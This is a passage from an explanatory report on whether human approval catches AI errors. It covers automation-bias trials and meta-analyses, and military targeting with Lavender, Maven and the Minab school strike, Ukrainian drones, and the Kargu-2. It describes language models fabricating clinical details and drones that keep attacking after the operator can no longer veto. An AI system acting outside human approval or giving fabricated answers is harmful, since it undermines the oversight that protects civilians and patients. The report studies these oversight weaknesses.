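In other cases doctors caught the machine's mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. They spotted the fabrications most of the time, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. The model made these mistakes on its own, and the cardiologists often called them mild, as when it assumed a patient's sex. Researchers who plant errors may choose more misleading ones, so their trials could exaggerate how often doctors are fooled. But the 6.5% came from the cardiologists' own reports, which may leave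 out errors they didn't notice.

### When a person makes the machine worse

Many experiments have compared people alone, machines alone and the two together without planting errors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, which is close to having a human in the loop.

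Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By this measure, combinations of people and machines did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). In tasks that required choosing between fixed options, as an approver does, the combinations fell slightly further behind the better of the two (*g* = −0.27).

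The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the machine, the combination beat both (0.46). When the machine was better, adding a person reduced its performance (−0.54). One set of experiments they discuss used the same procedure and a machine with the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | Machine alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
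| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. This hypothesis fits the West Point figures. It is also a problem for human approval, because armies and hospitals will most want to use a machine for tasks it does better than their staff.

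*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 in the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect in either direction, which suggested that the loss might be disappearing. But it returned in an update dated 26 October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers, almost all of them new and all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955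 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure relies on a small part of the evidence. AI agents found, read and coded the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

These averages usually treat all mistakes as equal, which someone deciding whether to require human approval shouldn't do. In the invented example, the machine alone is right 90% of the time. Adding the reviewer who catches 30% of its errors lowers that to 88.5%, because the reviewer blocks more good attacks than bad ones. A meta-analysis would record this as a loss, but an army that thinks a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a missed one would still want the reviewer.

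### What improves checking

The best recent evidence supports giving the reviewer a second source of information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average judgement of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

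The score covered sound cases as well as flawed ones, which matters because a warning can make people suspicious of everything. In the invented example, a warning that doubled the catch rate to 60% but tripled wrongful rejections to 15% would prevent 30 more bad attacks and block 90 more good ones. The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light helped. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green even though the doctor needs a warning.

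A second source is most useful when the reviewer can check it quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could verify almost nothing.

Extra time alone does not ensure that people catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan averaged twelve and a half minutes per case and still accepted planted errors. By comparison, reviews of targets in Gaza reportedly took seconds, though that is disputed. Time pressure may well make people miss more errors. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the Pakistan trial, lists it among the likely causes of automation bias, along with fatigue. In the nine-country study, people switched about 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the effect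 of time alone is unknown.

**Deciding before seeing the advice** doesn't always stop people from deferring to a machine. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment committed themselves to an answer first, and most still gave it up when the robot disagreed. The researchers suggest a period of deliberation before the advice, or advice only on request, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think harder reduced overtrust. But the doctors in Pakistan could choose whether to consult the AI, and that didn't protect them either. Recording a first answer at least shows when somebody changed their mind after seeing the advice, so a commander could ask for a second look at those cases.

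The evidence on training is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI after learning how to use it. The doctors in Pakistan still followed errors after twenty hours of such training, though without an untrained group we can't tell how much worse they might have done without it. Training people in the task itself looks more promising, given the cadets' skill at recognising aircraft and the experienced radiologists' smaller losses.

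Explanations from the machine are an unreliable safeguard, and a fluent one can make a wrong answer more convincing. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 update, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but that comparison doesn't show whether people caught more of the machine's errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a misleading answer did no better after they also saw the model's reasoning.

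In the 2026 update, giving the person and the machine different parts of the work was associated with better results. For a strike, the machine might identify the vehicle while a person, without seeing the machine's recommendation, checks for civilians nearby. No experiment described here has tested that arrangement with weapons.

Any of these measures could become less effective as people get used to the machine. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its errors after the researchers removed it, and the errors did not become less frequent over the following trials. A reviewer who learned the job with a machine may therefore repeat its mistakes even when deciding first and alone.

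## Human approval in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

An experimenter can plant errors in a machine's advice and count how many a reviewer catches. Nobody can do that in a war, so outsiders depend on accounts from people with their own interests to protect. Official statements are good evidence of what the rules require, but weaker evidence of what happened on a busy night. Manufacturers know their machines better than most people do, but they also want to sell them. Named witnesses have reputations to lose. Unnamed witnesses may speak more freely, but readers can't judge what they were able to see.

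### Lavender and the 20-second review

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, software that they said the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The two publications had already reported on the Gospel, which marks buildings. According to Common Dreams, their reporter Yuval Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets. All six spoke anonymously, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

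According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to check why it had chosen somebody or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer described the people approving targets as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male, even though the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. Ynetnews reports that this error rate came from a random sample checked by the intelligence unit, and that the army approved wide use of Lavender based on that result.

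The list reportedly reached 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could check them all in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so these aren't casualty figures.

What the reviewer checks matters more here than the 20 seconds he spends checking. Confirming that a target is male catches an error only when the machine has marked a woman. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, and any such man would pass this check even if the reviewer spent an hour on it.

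The IDF rejected much of this in a written reply to the Guardian, which had seen the officers' accounts before publication.

| Point | The report by +972 | The IDF's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | An AI system that marks people for attack | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Whether AI identifies militants | Yes, with about 10% errors | No, and no AI system predicts who is one |
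| Check before a strike | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target is male | An independent examination by an analyst, using legal definitions |
| Attacks on homes | Another system gives an alert when a marked person comes home | There is no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes |

The two accounts contradict each other on what the software does. Both may be right about the checking, since the IDF describes what its directives require and the officer describes what he did. In its reply, the IDF doesn't say how long an examination takes or how many names analysts rejected. A rejection rate would be the most useful figure it could publish, because a reviewer who almost never rejects a name is hard to distinguish from one who approves names without checking them.

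Other sources support the broader claim that software sped up the production of targets. IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information, according to UPI (2024). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The Conversation's description of the Gospel generating targets "almost automatically" also came from +972. The 20-second figure, the most quoted in the argument, seems to come from only one unnamed officer.

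### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used a similar arrangement on a larger scale when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a Palantir conference that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack it. Anthropic's Claude, the model at the centre of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, ran inside Maven.

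Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer, reports in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. It is less clear how many of these Maven proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day, but Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes the extent of Maven's use as uncertain. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

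Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign against Iran, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", as New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reports. Cooper was describing his own command, and nobody seems to have produced evidence that Maven launched anything by itself. American doctrine also leaves the decision to strike with military commanders.

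But Cooper also said that the tools did in seconds what had taken hours or days. He did not say how long people had to make the final decisions. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that isn't how long each review took, because many people were working at once and some of the targets had been on file for years.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. If 20 people worked on 1,000 targets for 24 hours straight, they could give each target 29 minutes of one person's time, while 2,000 people could give each one 48 hours. The military hasn't published how many people prepared the Iranian list, so these figures only illustrate how a hundredfold saving in labour reduces the time available for noticing mistakes.

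Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators had to review each target was "exceedingly small" (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Feldstein is an outside expert and did not claim to have watched the reviews.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Other counts range from 156 to at least 175.

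The building stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main US target database still listed it as a military site. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them with a digital tool that was not connected to the database. People reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also reports that commanders can ask for a separate check of the intelligence behind a target, but this check is optional and it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

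Much of the rest comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, mostly without naming them. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports them as saying that the order for an overwhelming opening attack had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* also repeats their claims that Maven had condensed hours of staff work into minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams, which had suffered cuts, reviewed the site.

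Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Palantir has an interest in defending itself, but people familiar with its contracts also said that the government was responsible for the data, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. These statements and the officials' account can all be true. The staff relied on Maven for a check that it was not built to perform, and the software would not have warned them that nobody was performing it.

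The effects of time and information are unusually easy to separate in this case. The database entry listed the site as military, so an officer could have studied it for a whole day without learning otherwise, but two minutes with public satellite images might have led the officer to refuse approval. A play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Targeting staff reportedly used images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is odd because images from 2018 already showed a football field and brightly painted buildings, so either the staff's images were older than reported or somebody misread them.

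The building had been in the same place for years, so unlike an incoming missile, it did not require a quick decision. American leaders set the pace of the attack. They may have had good military reasons to hit many sites before Iran could respond, but those reasons don't explain why every site on the list had to be attacked on the first day without anyone checking whether its use had changed.

Accounts differ on how much the software is to blame. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the error to people, citing unnamed sources, and called the early speculation about AI wrong. The law professor Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with earlier American strikes on an Afghan medical facility in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and on a misidentified family group in 2021,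 which killed ten. Armies made such mistakes before they had Maven. Bloomberg's later account is compatible with blaming people, because relying too heavily on a machine is also a human error.

No official finding about the role of AI is public. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that there was still no final accounting after 120 days, although the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school. In October, unnamed sources said that Pentagon officials meant to hold the report until after the midterm elections, while the department said the inquiry was continuing. O'Connor found that the report was still unreleased on 26 November. A UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate, but this does not settle what the software contributed.

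One deadly error among 13,000 targets does little to show whether Maven made strikes more or less accurate overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the system's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, though this may have had other causes, such as a change in the number or kind of strikes. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. Without such checks, an army can't know how many errors its reviewers catch.

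After the strike, Palantir added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the tool had already found some. It may help, but a tool that reads only the old database could not have found the 2019 note.

### Why Ukrainian drones finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, people worry more about whether the order will get through than about how quickly a human can approve it. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching live video from its camera and sending steering commands by radio. Jamming drowns out these signals with noise, and the interference gets worse as the drone nears its target, because the jammer is often on or near the target.

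Radio power falls with the square of distance, so when a drone flies from 1,000 metres to 100 metres from a jammer, the jamming it receives becomes 100 times as strong. The pilot may be 5 kilometres behind, so the pilot's signal hardly changes. The drone also has to descend, which puts trees and buildings between its antenna and the pilot's. The link therefore tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most.

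Last-stretch guidance lets a drone continue its attack after losing its radio link. The pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and locks on to it, and software on the drone then follows the vehicle's image and steers towards it without needing the radio. The pilot approves the strike by locking on and can still veto it until the link fails, after which nobody can stop the drone. At 25 metres a second, it needs 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, which is long enough for a car full of civilians to pull up beside the target.

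The person is therefore in the loop at the start of the flight and out of it by the end. Under the Pentagon's directive, the drone would probably count as semi-autonomous, like a fire-and-forget missile.

The difficult case is a drone that loses both its link to the pilot and its target, perhaps because the truck it was following has driven into smoke. Its designers might have it fly on to the last known position, crash harmlessly, climb and try to reach the pilot again, or search for another truck. The drone chooses its own target only if it searches for another truck, and that option may differ from the others by a few lines of software. Tracking can also slip from one vehicle to another when two pass close together, so that the drone accidentally hits a vehicle nobody chose.

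Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that drones with this kind of autonomy reached their targets about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for drones without it. Nobody seems to have tested the figures independently, but even a much smaller gain would be hard for an army to give up.

Finding a target is harder than following one. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He seems to mean targets that the software has to spot by itself. A manufacturer has little reason to understate what its technology can do, which makes his admission more believable than a boast. Livingstone compares it with Pentagon data published in 2024, in which human analysts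 identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling below 30% in bad conditions. These figures are old for AI, and newer software may do better.

Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone said they always leave the final decision to strike to a person, because the risk of killing the wrong people is too high. Their position comes closest to the refusal some soldiers express in surveys, but it is based on reliability rather than principle. They also have customers and foreign partners who want to hear that a person decides.

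Companies' policies are weak evidence of what pilots would accept at the front. Chatham House reports that a Ukrainian deputy defence minister has said AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams a month to identify targets and put them on a map. This statement describes help before an attack and doesn't cover what a drone may do after losing contact with its pilot. Nobody seems to have surveyed Ukrainian pilots about that the way researchers surveyed Australian cadets.

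An army can sometimes overcome jamming without giving up the pilot's veto by using drones that trail a thin optical fibre. Jammers can't affect the cable, so the pilot sees the target and can turn the drone away until the moment of impact. However, the reel adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break.

### The drone in Libya

In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on fighting in Libya the year before. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It said the weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". News reports soon described this as perhaps the first time a machine had attacked people autonomously.

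The panel's claim was narrower. It did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own target, and it did not show its evidence for what mode the weapons were in. The head of the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, but he showed no evidence either. He had an obvious interest in denying it, and the company had advertised the drone's autonomous features.

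Wreckage can identify a drone's model, but it can't show whether the drone chose its own target or a pilot locked it onto one before losing the link. Witnesses on the ground would see the same dive in either case. To tell the difference, an investigator would need the drone's log, its software settings and a record of what was on the pilot's screen. The side that launched the drone holds these records and has little reason to publish them. The lack of a proven autonomous killing is therefore poor evidence that none has happened, and a report of one deserves suspicion unless it comes with those records.

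### Refusal under pressure

| Case | What a person approved | Time to refuse | What the person could check | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | A strike on a marked person | About 20 seconds | Mainly that the target was male | One unnamed officer, contradicted by an official statement |
| Minab | A strike on a listed military site | Unknown; hours of preparation reportedly became minutes | An outdated database entry | Unnamed officials, with no released findings |
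| Ukrainian drone | One target on the screen | Until the link fails | Live video of the target | Named and unnamed manufacturers |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A UN panel, contradicted by the manufacturer |

The Ukrainian pilot is the least able to stop the weapon but may make the best-informed decision, because the camera shows the target at the moment of approval. The officers who reviewed targets for Gaza and Iran could in principle have refused at any point before launch, but had little to base a refusal on if the unnamed sources are right.

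Reviewers may also have had little encouragement to reject names. One Israeli intelligence officer, quoted by Ynetnews, said that superiors were always pressing for more targets. Under that pressure, a reviewer can expect trouble for rejecting names and none for approving them, at least until an approval turns out badly. Formal authority to refuse gives reviewers much less real control when refusing slows the output by which commanders measure success.

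None of these accounts describes a crew that left a weapon switched off because it would act without approval. Crews in Gaza and Iran would hardly have faced that choice, since both militaries insist that people approved every strike. According to the unnamed officers, the people checking the system's output did so less carefully under pressure but kept using the system. This weighs against the expectation that operators will defend meaningful approval by refusing to work without it. Some may have objected or asked for a transfer, but the published record would rarely show it.

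Ukraine offers a better test. A pilot whose link is likely to fail before he can lock on to a target must decide in advance whether to let the drone search for one by itself or accept losing it. If pilots have a working search mode but leave it off and accept the losses, they are treating human approval as a requirement.
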